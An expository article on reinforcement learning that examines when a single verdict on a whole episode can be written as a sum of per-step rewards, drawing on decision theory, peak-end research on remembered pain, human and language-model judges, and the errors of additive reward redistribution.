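# Episode verdicts that do not decompose into per-step rewards

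## When is a judgement of a whole episode not a sum of step rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In most of the theory, the value of a whole run is the sum of its step rewards. People who judge finished work often use rules that are not stated as sums. An examiner may fail a proof for one false line, however good the rest, and an editor may reject a report whose two halves contradict each other. Some of these rules can be rewritten as sums of step rewards, some as a function of such a sum, and some as neither.

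### The standard model

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a version in which a run has a fixed number of steps, H. The process has states, actions, a starting state, probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action, and a reward $r_h(s,a)$ for taking action a in state s at step h. One full run is an episode. Its record of states and actions, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_H, a_H)$, is the trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the current state, so a reward of the form $r_h(s,a)$ is a Markov reward.

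A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the episode. If the goal is a sum of Markov rewards, a Markov policy is enough. Later choices can't change the rewards already earned, so the best way to continue from a given state doesn't depend on what came before. Standard algorithms rely on this when they work backwards from the last step, valuing each state as the current reward plus the expected value of the next state (the Bellman equation).

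Suppose an overseer looks at the finished episode and gives it a verdict $V(\tau)$, either a score or a yes or no. The verdict is additive if there are Markov rewards whose sum equals $V(\tau)$ on every possible trajectory, and holistic otherwise.

An agent can learn from a holistic verdict. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to improve its behaviour, need only one total score per episode, $V(\tau)$. They make every action in the episode slightly more likely if the score was high and slightly less likely if it was low, usually relative to some baseline. In symbols, the direction of improvement is the average of $V(\tau)\sum_h \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$, where $\pi(a_h \mid s_h)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action taken. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, write this formula for a sum of rewards,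 and Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, write it for scores that are not sums. The updates are noisy because good and bad steps in the same run become more or less likely together, and only averaging over many runs separates them. Developers of language model agents mostly accept this noise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls one outcome score spread over the whole trajectory "the workhorse" and lists credit for individual turns as an open problem. Additivity therefore matters when the aim is to work out what a single step was worth.

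### The interchange test

Suppose an agent writes a two-part report, one part per step, and uses either metric or imperial units in each part. An editor accepts the report (score 1) if both parts use the same units and rejects it (score 0) if they differ. While the agent writes the second part, the state records only that the second part is due, not which units the first part used.

Could an engineer hand out rewards for each part separately so that they always add up to the editor's verdict? There is a quick way to find out. If every first step can occur with every second step, a two-step verdict is additive exactly when

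$$V(a,b) + V(a',b') = V(a,b') + V(a',b)$$

for all first steps a, a′ and all second steps b, b′. In words: take two episodes, swap their second halves, and the combined score must not change.

If $V(a,b) = r_1(a) + r_2(b)$, the equation holds because both sides sum the same four rewards. Conversely, if the equation holds for all episodes, we can choose any reference episode $(a_0, b_0)$ and define $r_1(a) = V(a,b_0)$ and $r_2(b) = V(a_0,b) - V(a_0,b_0)$. Setting $a' = a_0$ and $b' = b_0$ in the equation then gives $V(a,b) = r_1(a) + r_2(b)$, so the verdict is additive, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ as step rewards.

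The editor's rule is not a sum of step rewards. Two consistent reports score 2 together, but swapping their second parts leaves two mixed reports that score 0. The rule "both steps must be correct" is not a sum either. A fully correct episode and a fully wrong one score 1 together, but after the swap each contains one error and they score 0. Ren and Xie call this second rule the all-success outcome and write it as a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1. Its expected value is the probability of completing the episode without a failed stage.

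Decision theorists call this condition additive independence. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility*, define it through lotteries: attributes are additively independent if a person's preference between two lotteries depends only on the separate probabilities of each attribute and not on any correlation between them. They state that this holds exactly when the person's utility is a sum with one term per attribute. Their example is someone who assigns utility 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to health alone, 1 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A lottery that makes all four combinations equally likely is worth 2 on average. A lottery that gives both or neither, with equal chances, is worth 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are each one half in both lotteries. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*,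 points out that changing the 5 to a 3 makes the example additive, and calls the property "arithmetic in nature". That change alters the sizes of the utilities but not the order of the four outcomes.

| Verdict or utility | V(a,b) + V(a′,b′) | V(a,b′) + V(a′,b) | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of correct steps | 2 + 0 | 1 + 1 | yes |
| Both steps correct | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | no |
| Same units | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | no |
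| Health and wealth (Bacchus and Grove) | 5 + 0 | 2 + 1 | no |
| Health and wealth (Shoham's change) | 3 + 0 | 2 + 1 | yes |

The lottery version also applies to policies. One agent flips a coin at the start to choose the units for the whole report, and another flips a new coin for each of the two parts. Both write each part in metric half the time, so any step rewards give them the same expected total. But the editor accepts every report from the first agent and only half of those from the second.

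The same idea extends to longer episodes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that, for any number of coordinates, if expected utility depends only on each coordinate's separate probabilities, then utility is a sum of one-coordinate terms. This lemma is implied by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's work from 1970. The proof fixes a baseline and finds each term by varying one coordinate at a time. This suggests a check for an episode of H steps in which all combinations are possible. We can record how the verdict changes when each step alone departs from a baseline episode, then see whether adding those changes predicts the verdict when several steps depart at once. For a ten-line proof that passes only if every line is right, the baseline can be a correct proof, with verdict 1. Any single error changes the verdict by −1. If the changes added,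 two errors would give a verdict of 1 − 2 = −1, but the actual verdict is 0.

### Late sums, bent sums and neither

A single score given at the end of an episode can still be a sum of step rewards. Efroni and colleagues study an agent that sees its states and actions but learns only the sum of its rewards, after the episode ends. In one of their examples, a self-driving car, a person could plausibly rate a whole drive but would be reluctant to rate every moment of it. The step rewards still exist in this setting. Each episode gives one noisy linear equation in them, so the algorithm can estimate them by least squares. The agent still aims to maximize expected total reward, but it gets information about reward late.

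Ren and Xie make the same distinction. In part of their analysis, the goal is still to maximise the expected sum of step rewards, and only the observations are less informative. In another part, the goal is to maximise the outcome itself, which may combine the step rewards non-linearly. They warn that forcing such a goal into a cumulative reward "can change the quantity one intends to optimize".

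The mildest departure from additivity is an increasing function of a sum. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study yes-or-no verdicts in which the chance of a "yes" is the logistic function, $\mu(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, of a weighted sum of features of the trajectory. If those features are themselves sums over steps, a trajectory with a higher total always has a higher chance of a "yes". Even so, a policy that maximises the expected total may not maximise the overall chance of a "yes".

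Suppose the chance of a "yes" verdict is $\mu(R)$, where $R$ is the episode's total reward and $\mu$ is the logistic function. If each policy's total is certain, the policy with the highest total also has the highest chance of a "yes". If totals are random, the two rankings can differ, because averaging $\mu(R)$ over the possible totals generally doesn't give $\mu$ of the average total. For example, suppose that one policy always reaches a total of 2, and another reaches 0 or 5 with equal probability. The second policy has the higher expected total, 2.5 against 2. But the first has the higher chance of a "yes", at $\mu(2) \approx 0.88$ against about 0.75, the average of $\mu(0) = 0.50$ and $\mu(5) \approx 0.99$.

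Because the function bends, the agent also benefits from remembering its running total. Suppose the last step offers a choice between adding nothing and taking a fair gamble on plus or minus 2. An agent with a running total of 2 should decline the gamble, which would lower its chance of a "yes" from 0.88 to 0.74. An agent at −2 should accept, because the gamble raises its chance from 0.12 to 0.26. If the state does not include the running total, no Markov policy can do both. This is why Chatterji and colleagues stress that the best policy may be non-Markovian even when the features are sums over the steps.

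The verdict "both steps correct" is also an increasing function of a sum, provided that "increasing" allows flat stretches. The sum is the number of correct steps, and the function outputs 1 if that number reaches two and 0 otherwise. This never reverses the order of the counts, but it creates a tie, since one correct step scores the same as none.

Rankings of finished episodes cannot show whether the underlying verdict is a sum of step rewards or a strictly increasing function of that sum, because both give the same ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out more generally that noiseless comparisons between trajectories carry only ordinal information, which is not enough to find the best policy in a stochastic environment. Preferences between lotteries over trajectories are enough,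 because they fix the return up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant, and neither change affects which policy is best. A judge who makes mistakes can also be more informative than a perfect one. If errors become more frequent as two episodes get closer in value, in the pattern known as Boltzmann noise, the error rate shows how far apart the episodes are.

The "same units" rule is different because no increasing function of a sum can reproduce it, even one with flat stretches. Suppose one did, and call the sum S. Both consistent reports pass and both mixed reports fail, so each consistent report must have a larger S than each mixed one. The S values of the two consistent reports must then add up to more than those of the two mixed reports. But because S is a sum, the two totals are equal by the interchange test, which is a contradiction.

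The symptom to look for is a reversal. If the second part is in metric, metric is the better choice for the first part, and if the second part is in imperial, imperial is better. A sum cannot behave like this, and bending the sum does not help. Economists call the absence of such reversals coordinate independence. According to *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026), independence alone does not guarantee that a ranking over two coordinates comes from a sum. The ranking must also satisfy the hexagon condition, which requires certain chains of ties to be consistent with one another. With three coordinates that matter, the hexagon condition follows from independence. (Theorems of this type usually assume continuous quantities, so for a handful of discrete options they are a guide and not a ready-made test.)

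An agent that controls everything can satisfy the editor by writing both parts in metric. Prajapat and colleagues prove that in any deterministic process with a fixed starting state, the best Markov policy does as well as the best history-dependent one, even for scores that are not sums. This can fail when the process is random. Suppose the client's data arrive in metric or imperial with equal probability, and the first part copies those units. An agent that remembers the first part can match it every time. A Markov policy whose state records only that the second part is due gets half its reports accepted, whichever units it prefers.

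### Every verdict is a sum of increments that depend on history

There is a sense in which any verdict at all is a sum. Let $\tau_t$ stand for the first t steps of the episode, and give every partial trajectory some value $V(\tau_t)$, with 0 for the empty one. Then

$$V(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \left[ V(\tau_t) - V(\tau_{t-1}) \right],$$

because each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and everything cancels except the last. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use it for text from language models. They prove that any reward for a whole response is a sum of one term per token (a word or piece of a word), as long as each term may depend on all the text up to that point and the model's internal features keep different beginnings apart.

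For the two-part report, one could assign the value ½ to every half-finished report. Writing the first part then earns ½ in either metric or imperial units. Writing the second part in metric earns another ½ if the first part was metric and −½ if it was imperial, so the totals are 1 and 0, as required. These increments are not Markov rewards, because the same action in the same recorded state earns two different rewards. The identity therefore does not contradict the interchange test.

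The values of partial trajectories are also a free choice. Setting them all to 0 satisfies the identity and puts the entire verdict on the last step, where the overseer put it. A telescoping sum therefore does not determine which step deserves the credit. A sensible choice of partial values can still help a good deal. Prajapat and colleagues consider a drone that surveys gorilla nests, where a new location is worth less if the drone has already covered its surroundings. The natural value of a partial route is the area covered so far, and the increment is the area that the latest location adds. Their version of the policy gradient credits each action only with the increments that come after it, which reduces the noise.

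*Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that increments telescope exactly in an undiscounted episode of finite length, but not under discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps in the future by $\gamma^t$ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.9 and the half-point values above, a consistent report receives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and a mixed one receives 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, although the editor rejected it. The simplest remedy is to give the whole verdict as a single reward at the end. Designers who want feedback along the way can add a shaping reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(\text{next state}) - \Phi(\text{current state})$ for some function Φ. The extra γ makes the discounted sum telescope again, and under standard conditions the best policies stay the same.

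Whether a verdict is a sum of step rewards therefore depends on both the rule and how much of the past the state contains. Suppose that the state at the second step records "the first part used metric" instead of "the second part is due". A reward of 1 for matching the recorded units is now an ordinary Markov reward, and it equals the verdict. The interchange test no longer applies, because swapping second halves would join an imperial first part to a state that records a metric one, which cannot happen in a real episode. Adding this kind of summary to the state is called state augmentation. The editor's rule needs only one extra bit, but the general solution of storing every state visited so far makes the number of states grow exponentially, as Prajapat and colleagues point out.

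## Do human and automated judges add up the steps?

The editor and the examiner in the earlier examples follow known rules. Real judges rarely state their rule, so researchers have to infer it, usually by comparing ratings of single moments with a rating of the whole. Psychologists have done this for pain and pleasure since the early 1990s. Their results are strong evidence that people don't simply add up the moments, but it is less clear what they do instead.

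### More pain, better memory

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, students put the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds as the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. The students then chose which trial to repeat. A judge who adds up discomfort would choose the short trial, because the long one has the same first 60 seconds plus 30 more seconds of discomfort.

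Yet 22 of the 32 chose the long trial. The preference came mainly from the 21 students whose discomfort fell at the end by at least 2 points on a scale from 0 to 14. Seventeen of them chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. In a repeat without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial. More than half of the original students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this knowledge had little to do with their choice.

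The explanation that Kahneman and colleagues offer is now known as the peak-end rule: people judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one. If $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ are the ratings of discomfort at each moment, a simple version of the rule is

$$V_{\text{PE}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\max_t x_t + x_T\right).$$

In an earlier experiment they describe, people judged a whole experience from a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly given by someone else every five minutes. The participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8.

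| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

The sum moves in the opposite direction to people's judgements. The average moves slightly in the same direction as them, while the peak-end score falls by a quarter. Across all the series in that experiment, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variance in people's judgements, and adding duration explained only another 3%. Psychologists call this near-indifference to length "duration neglect". Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) also found that tripling the length of a short film clip had no independent effect on how viewers rated it afterwards.

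When episodes have a fixed number of steps, much of the peak-end rule is additive, because the end term is a reward at the last step and the average is the sum of the ratings divided by a constant. Only the peak fails the interchange test. Suppose each moment in a two-step episode rates 8 or 2. The episodes (8, 8) and (2, 2) have peak-end scores of 8 and 2, for a total of 10. Swapping their second halves gives (8, 2), which scores 5, and (2, 8), which scores 8, for a total of 13. When episodes vary in length, the average is no longer a sum of step rewards either, since adding a moment rated 4 lowers the average of 2, 5, 8 but raises the average of 1, 1, 1.

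Redelmeier and Kahneman had colonoscopy patients report their pain every 60 seconds during procedures lasting 4 to 69 minutes. According to Kahneman and colleagues, pain at the worst and final moments predicted the patients' later ratings well, and duration had no significant effect. The doctor and nurse, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also judged each patient's overall discomfort, and their judgements followed the same pattern. They are the closest equivalent in this literature to an overseer who watches someone else's episode.

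Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tested the effect in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This made the final minutes less painful, at 1.7 on a ten-point scale against 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards these patients rated the total discomfort of the procedure at 4.4 out of 10, against 4.9, a small but real difference.

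### Peak and end, or just the average?

The same trial gives a reason to doubt the formula. Patients' ratings of total discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with the peak (0.44), the final minutes (0.33) or duration (0.10). Episodes with a high peak usually have a high average too, so a strong correlation with the peak doesn't show that people ignore everything else.

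Later studies still find duration neglect but weaken the claim about peaks and ends. Alaybek and colleagues (2022) combined 174 effect sizes in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found that the peak-end score correlated at 0.58 with overall evaluations, about as strongly as the plain average did. Duration had essentially no effect. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, which used a demanding mental task, the average, the peak and the end each helped predict people's later ratings, but the running total did not.

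Milder and more varied experiences fit the peak-end rule less well. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual-reality film with both happy and violent scenes, and averages predicted their memory of it better than peaks and ends did. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. If the rule held, a good gift followed by a lesser one should please people less than the good gift alone, but no age group showed this effect.

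In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) had 1,889 people report how happy they felt several times a day for four weeks, then look back at the end. The average of the momentary reports explained 45.7% of the variation in how happy people said they were "in general". Adding each person's happiest and last moments raised this only to 48.1%. Some participants also estimated their average response over the four weeks. Neither the happiest moment nor the last made a detectable difference to those estimates, but the happiest week did.

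Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. They conclude that the peak-end rule competes with an averaging rule and does relatively better when an episode is intense and falls into clear segments. They also report that duration counts again when something draws attention to it, and that the influence of peaks and ends on memory fades after some weeks. An overseer who reads a time-stamped log soon after the run may therefore judge quite differently from a patient leaving hospital. When episodes are equally long, step rewards can represent the verdicts of an overseer who averages. Unequal lengths and any extra weight given to the worst moment make this difficult.

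### Preferences between clips of an agent's behaviour

Developers often train agents on human choices between two short clips of behaviour. In the usual model, people compare the clips' summed rewards. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the clips, the chance that someone prefers $\sigma_1$ is $\mu\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)$, where $\mu$ is the logistic function, as before.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher summed reward, since nothing bad has happened so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is that people compare regret, which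 measures how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

In this formula, $V^*(s)$ is the expected future reward of an agent that acts optimally from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the agent takes action $a$ first. The clip with lower regret is more likely to win.

To test the two models, they taught people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin flip (lower is better). These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the choices people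 actually made. The ranking is clear, but both models leave most of the behaviour unexplained. Since the players had learned the rewards as sums of money, ignorance of the rewards is unlikely to explain why summed reward predicted their choices poorly.

This result is compatible with additivity. Regret is a sum with one term per step, and each term depends only on the current state and action, so a judge who follows regret gives an additive verdict. The data are evidence against the assumption that the terms are the task's own rewards. The distinction matters less for finished episodes. If two complete episodes start in the same state and the environment is deterministic, regret and summed reward predict identical preferences. In a random environment, the predictions can differ because of luck. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high summed reward, but the purchase still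 counts as a mistake under regret.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a learner that fits the summed-reward model to people who judge by regret. The learner then treats the advantage, $Q^* - V^*$, as if it were the reward. This would do no harm if the learner copied the advantage exactly, because the advantage is zero for every optimal action and negative for all others, but a constant error could do a lot of harm. Knox and colleagues show that comparisons of summed reward between equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step. In a game where each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, changing −1 to +1 leaves all those comparisons unchanged, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal.

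Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, depending on their training and the interface. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores this possibility and notes that the summed-reward model is still attractive because it simplifies learning a reward function.

### Language models as judges

Language models now do much of this judging, and developers use the models' scores as rewards. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent uses software tools. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. Panels of three language models set the reference labels using written rubrics. Two people checked 291 pairs and agreed with each other well beyond chance.

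The safety rubric requires a holistic verdict, because the worst unsafe moment decides the label, however helpful the agent was before it. Many judges did not apply this rule. Wang and colleagues report that judges often failed to penalise a violation at the end of a trajectory if a run of harmless, successful turns came before it. A judge following the peak-end rule would have penalised the violation, since it is both the worst moment and the last one. These judges erred in the opposite direction from the students who held their hands in cold water, because they let good steps offset a bad one.

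Judges made other errors in which they also credited a step that looked good in isolation, even though the rest of the trajectory should have cancelled that credit. Some judges preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, as if every call deserved credit. When a user changed the request halfway through, weaker judges gave credit for completing the original plan. Judges also rewarded an agent for retrying after an error even when it repeated the same failed call.

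That is an interpretation of error patterns, and the benchmark was not designed to measure how judges aggregate steps. The best judge averaged 70% correct, where guessing gives 50%, and accuracy on the 51 safety pairs ranged from 41% to 85% among the general language models. This spread suggests that the problem is specific to some judges, and newer models may do better. Accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs above 32,000 tokens, so a judge may have missed a late violation because the input was long.

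Scores for single turns would help separate these explanations. If a judge rejects the violating turn when shown it in context but approves the whole trajectory, the error is in how it combines the turns. If it also approves the turn, it failed to recognise the violation. The interchange test also works on automated judges, because an experimenter can splice the second half of one trajectory onto the first half of another, wherever the result still makes sense, and ask for four verdicts instead of two.

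### Bias or value?

When a verdict is not a sum, the judge may be aggregating the steps badly, and training should correct for that. But the judge may also care about something that no sum expresses, which training should respect. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) mentions both possibilities. Its reward model carries a hidden state from step to step and can represent either one, so a good fit to the verdicts does not show which is right. Enlarging the state by hand doesn't show this either, because the editor's rule becomes a sum once the state records the units of the first part, and the peak-end rule does too once the state records the worst moment so far.

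Adding up the steps does not always give the correct answer. In the cold-water experiment, Kahneman and colleagues treat it as almost a logical principle that extra pain makes an episode worse, so the students erred when they departed from the sum. Under the safety rubric, the correct verdict is holistic, and a judge errs by letting good turns make up for a bad one.

When there is no rubric, one useful test is to offer the disputed part by itself. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that a student who had just spent 60 seconds in the cold water would choose 30 more seconds over a dry towel. They did not run this test, but if they are right, the students' verdict on the whole conflicts with the choice they would make about the part. By contrast, if the editor is asked halfway through a metric report which units should come next, the editor will say metric, which agrees with the final verdict.

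False beliefs about the episode are another sign of bias. On average, the students remembered the long trial as less cold at its most extreme moment, although both trials had reached the same temperature. If an experimenter shows judges the full record, they should revise a verdict that rests on a misremembered peak but keep one that reflects a preference for consistent units. Sensitivity to wording is weaker evidence of bias. In the data of Scharbert and colleagues, the effects of single moments disappeared when people had to estimate an average, but "in general, I feel happy" may be a different question with a different correct answer.

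These tests do not settle every case, because a biased memory can have real consequences. In the colonoscopy trial, 45% of the patients who ranked the procedure as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences later returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. Of the patients given the milder ending, 53% returned, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could be due to chance, though it became significant after adjustment for medical history and findings. A doctor could think that patients misjudge their total pain and still want them to leave with the better memory. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for this purpose, but that most who had experienced both versions would choose the longer one. They leave open which preference should count.

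## What goes wrong when additive step rewards are fitted to a holistic verdict?

When an overseer gives one score per episode, developers often train a model to spread that score over the steps, then train the agent on the model's step rewards. This can speed up learning because step rewards can be less noisy to learn from than whole-episode scores. The usual model assigns one Markov reward to each state and action, so its total for an episode is always a sum, whatever rule the overseer followed. If the verdict is holistic, this total must be wrong for some episodes, and the training data determine which ones.

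### The closest sum

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, describe the standard approach as a regression. Given a collection D of past episodes with their verdicts, training looks for the step rewards $\hat r$ with the smallest squared error. If the rewards may depend on the step number, this error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[\Big(V(\tau)-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\right].$$

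At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward $\hat r_h(s,a)$ is zero. This means that the errors average to zero over all the episodes in D that contain action a in state s at step h. If the steps vary independently of one another in the data, we can solve these equations directly. Writing $x_h$ for the state and action at step h, and $\bar V$ for the average verdict, the fitted total is

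$$\hat V(\tau)=\bar V+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\mathbb{E}_D[V\mid x_h]-\bar V\Big).$$

In words: a step earns the average verdict of the episodes that contain it, minus the average verdict of all episodes.

The same regression appears in research on teams of agents, with one term per agent instead of one per step. *COSAC* (2026) solves it in a single calculation per batch and describes the result as the best additive approximation under the distribution that produced the batch. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) interprets each agent's term as a comparison between its action and a default policy, the mixture of actions in the data. The fitted rewards therefore depend on how the agents behaved during data collection as well as on the task.

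### The same rule with different data

If each part is independently metric 80% of the time in the data, the average verdict under the editor's "same units" rule is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Reports with a metric first part pass 80% of the time, so a metric first part adds 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12. Reports with an imperial first part pass 20% of the time, so an imperial first part subtracts 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48. The same values apply to the second part.

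| Report | Verdict | Share of data | Fitted total, 80% metric | Fitted total, 50% metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, metric | 1 | 64% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Metric, imperial | 0 | 16% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Imperial, metric | 0 | 16% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Imperial, imperial | 1 | 4% | −0.28 | 0.50 |

The all-imperial report is acceptable but has the lowest total. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, since the regression approaches these values with unlimited data. A routine check of the fit might not reveal the problem either, because the fitted totals explain 53% of the variance in the verdicts and the largest error occurs on only 4% of the reports.

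If a fraction p of the parts are metric, the fitted reward is 2p − 1 higher for a metric part than for an imperial part. The difference is 0.6 when 80% of the parts are metric but −0.6 when only 20% are, so the same editor then appears to prefer imperial. With an even split, the difference is zero and every report gets the same total reward.

An agent that writes everything in metric would satisfy the editor, so the 80% fit can still lead to a good policy. But the fit fails when the agent can't choose the units of the first part. Suppose a client's data force the first part to be imperial, and the agent remembers this. The second part still earns 0.12 in metric and −0.48 in imperial, so the agent writes it in metric and the editor rejects the report. The fit can also fail to reward a skill the agent already has. If clients send metric and imperial data equally often, and the agent matches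 their units in the second part 80% of the time, then reports pass equally often whether the second part is metric or imperial. The fitted rewards are therefore all equal and don't encourage the agent to match more often.

The rule "both steps must be correct" leads to a subtler error. If each step is correct half the time, independently, the average verdict is 0.25. The additive fit starts from that average, adds 0.25 for each correct step and subtracts 0.25 for each wrong one. The fitted totals are therefore 0.75 for two correct steps, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for none. These totals put no episodes in the wrong order, but the distances between them are wrong. A policy that gets both steps right half the time and both wrong the other half has an average fitted total of 0.25, the same as a policy that always gets exactly one step right. The average verdict is 0.5 for the first policy and 0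 for the second.

A small change breaks this tie in favor of the worse policy. A policy that always gets the first step right and gets the second right 10% of the time has an average fitted total of 0.30. An agent trained on the fit would therefore choose it over the lottery, although it passes 10% of the time and the lottery passes 50%.

For longer episodes, the fitted reward for a correct step exceeds the reward for a wrong one by the probability that all the other steps are correct. In a ten-step task, this difference is about 0.39 if each step is correct 90% of the time, and 0.002 if each is correct half the time. An agent that is still bad at the task therefore gets almost no signal from the fitted rewards.

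### When the fit still points the right way

The fit is more reliable for small changes to the policy that produced the data. If we replace the verdict with the fitted total in the policy gradient, the gradient changes by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(V(\tau)-\hat V(\tau)\big)\sum_h\nabla\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\right].$$

For a Markov policy, each term in the sum over h depends only on the state and action at one step. The regression makes the errors average to zero over episodes that share a state and action at a given step, so the sum is zero. Training on the fitted total therefore gives the same average update direction as training on the verdict. In the units example, shifting probability towards metric in one part raises the chance of acceptance by 0.6 per unit of probability shifted, which equals the difference between the fitted rewards.

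The additive fit is therefore like a tangent to a curve, accurate near the point where it touches. A developer who refits the rewards to fresh data after every small change to a Markov policy is following the right slope. The flat rewards at the 50–50 split are also correct in this limited sense, because changing the units of one part without regard to the other doesn't change the chance of acceptance.

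The argument holds only if the data come from the current policy and a separate reward is fitted for each state, action and step. Many algorithms instead reuse episodes from a replay buffer, which were generated by many earlier policies. The argument also fails for history-dependent policies, because their gradient terms depend on more than the current state. That is why the fitted rewards did not reinforce the agent for matching its clients' units.

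### Four ways to share out a score

Researchers call methods of this kind reward redistribution. Most of the well-known ones solve the regression or something close to it.

The simplest method skips the regression. *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020) rewards a state and action with the average score of the past episodes that contain it. This method is usually called iterative relative credit refinement (IRCR). Ren and colleagues call the idea uniform reward redistribution, since every step in an episode gets equal credit for the result. With 80% metric data, a metric part earns 0.8 and an imperial part 0.2. If we halve these to put the two-part total on the scale of one verdict, all-metric reports total 0.8, mixed ones 0.5 and all-imperial ones 0.2, the same ranking as before. Uniform redistribution can also go wrong when the score is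 a true sum, because a useless action earns a high reward if it usually accompanies a useful one. Regression can separate the two if some episodes contain only one of them.

A practical difficulty with regression is that the model must compute a reward for every step of an episode to predict a single score. Randomized return decomposition (RRD), the method that Ren and colleagues propose, avoids this by sampling. It picks K steps at random, adds up their predicted rewards, multiplies the result by H/K to estimate the total for all H steps, and trains the model to bring this estimate close to the score. They prove that the expected loss equals the regression loss plus a penalty,

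$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim D}\left[H^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{h}\big(\hat r(s_h,a_h)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{H-1}\right)\right],$$

where the variance is over the steps of one episode. If K = H, the penalty disappears and only the regression is left. If K = 1, the best solution is uniform redistribution, divided by H. Their default, K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, gives the penalty about 1.5% of the weight that it has at K = 1.

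The penalty favours smooth rewards, which helps because there are far fewer scores than steps, so many different reward functions fit the scores equally well. In tests on simulated walking robots, with 30 runs per task, adding the penalty improved results in most environments. But the scores in these tests were true sums of per-step rewards, and the learned reward depends only on the current state and action, whatever the value of K. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes additive scores, and give the distance a robot runs and the time navigation takes as suitable examples.

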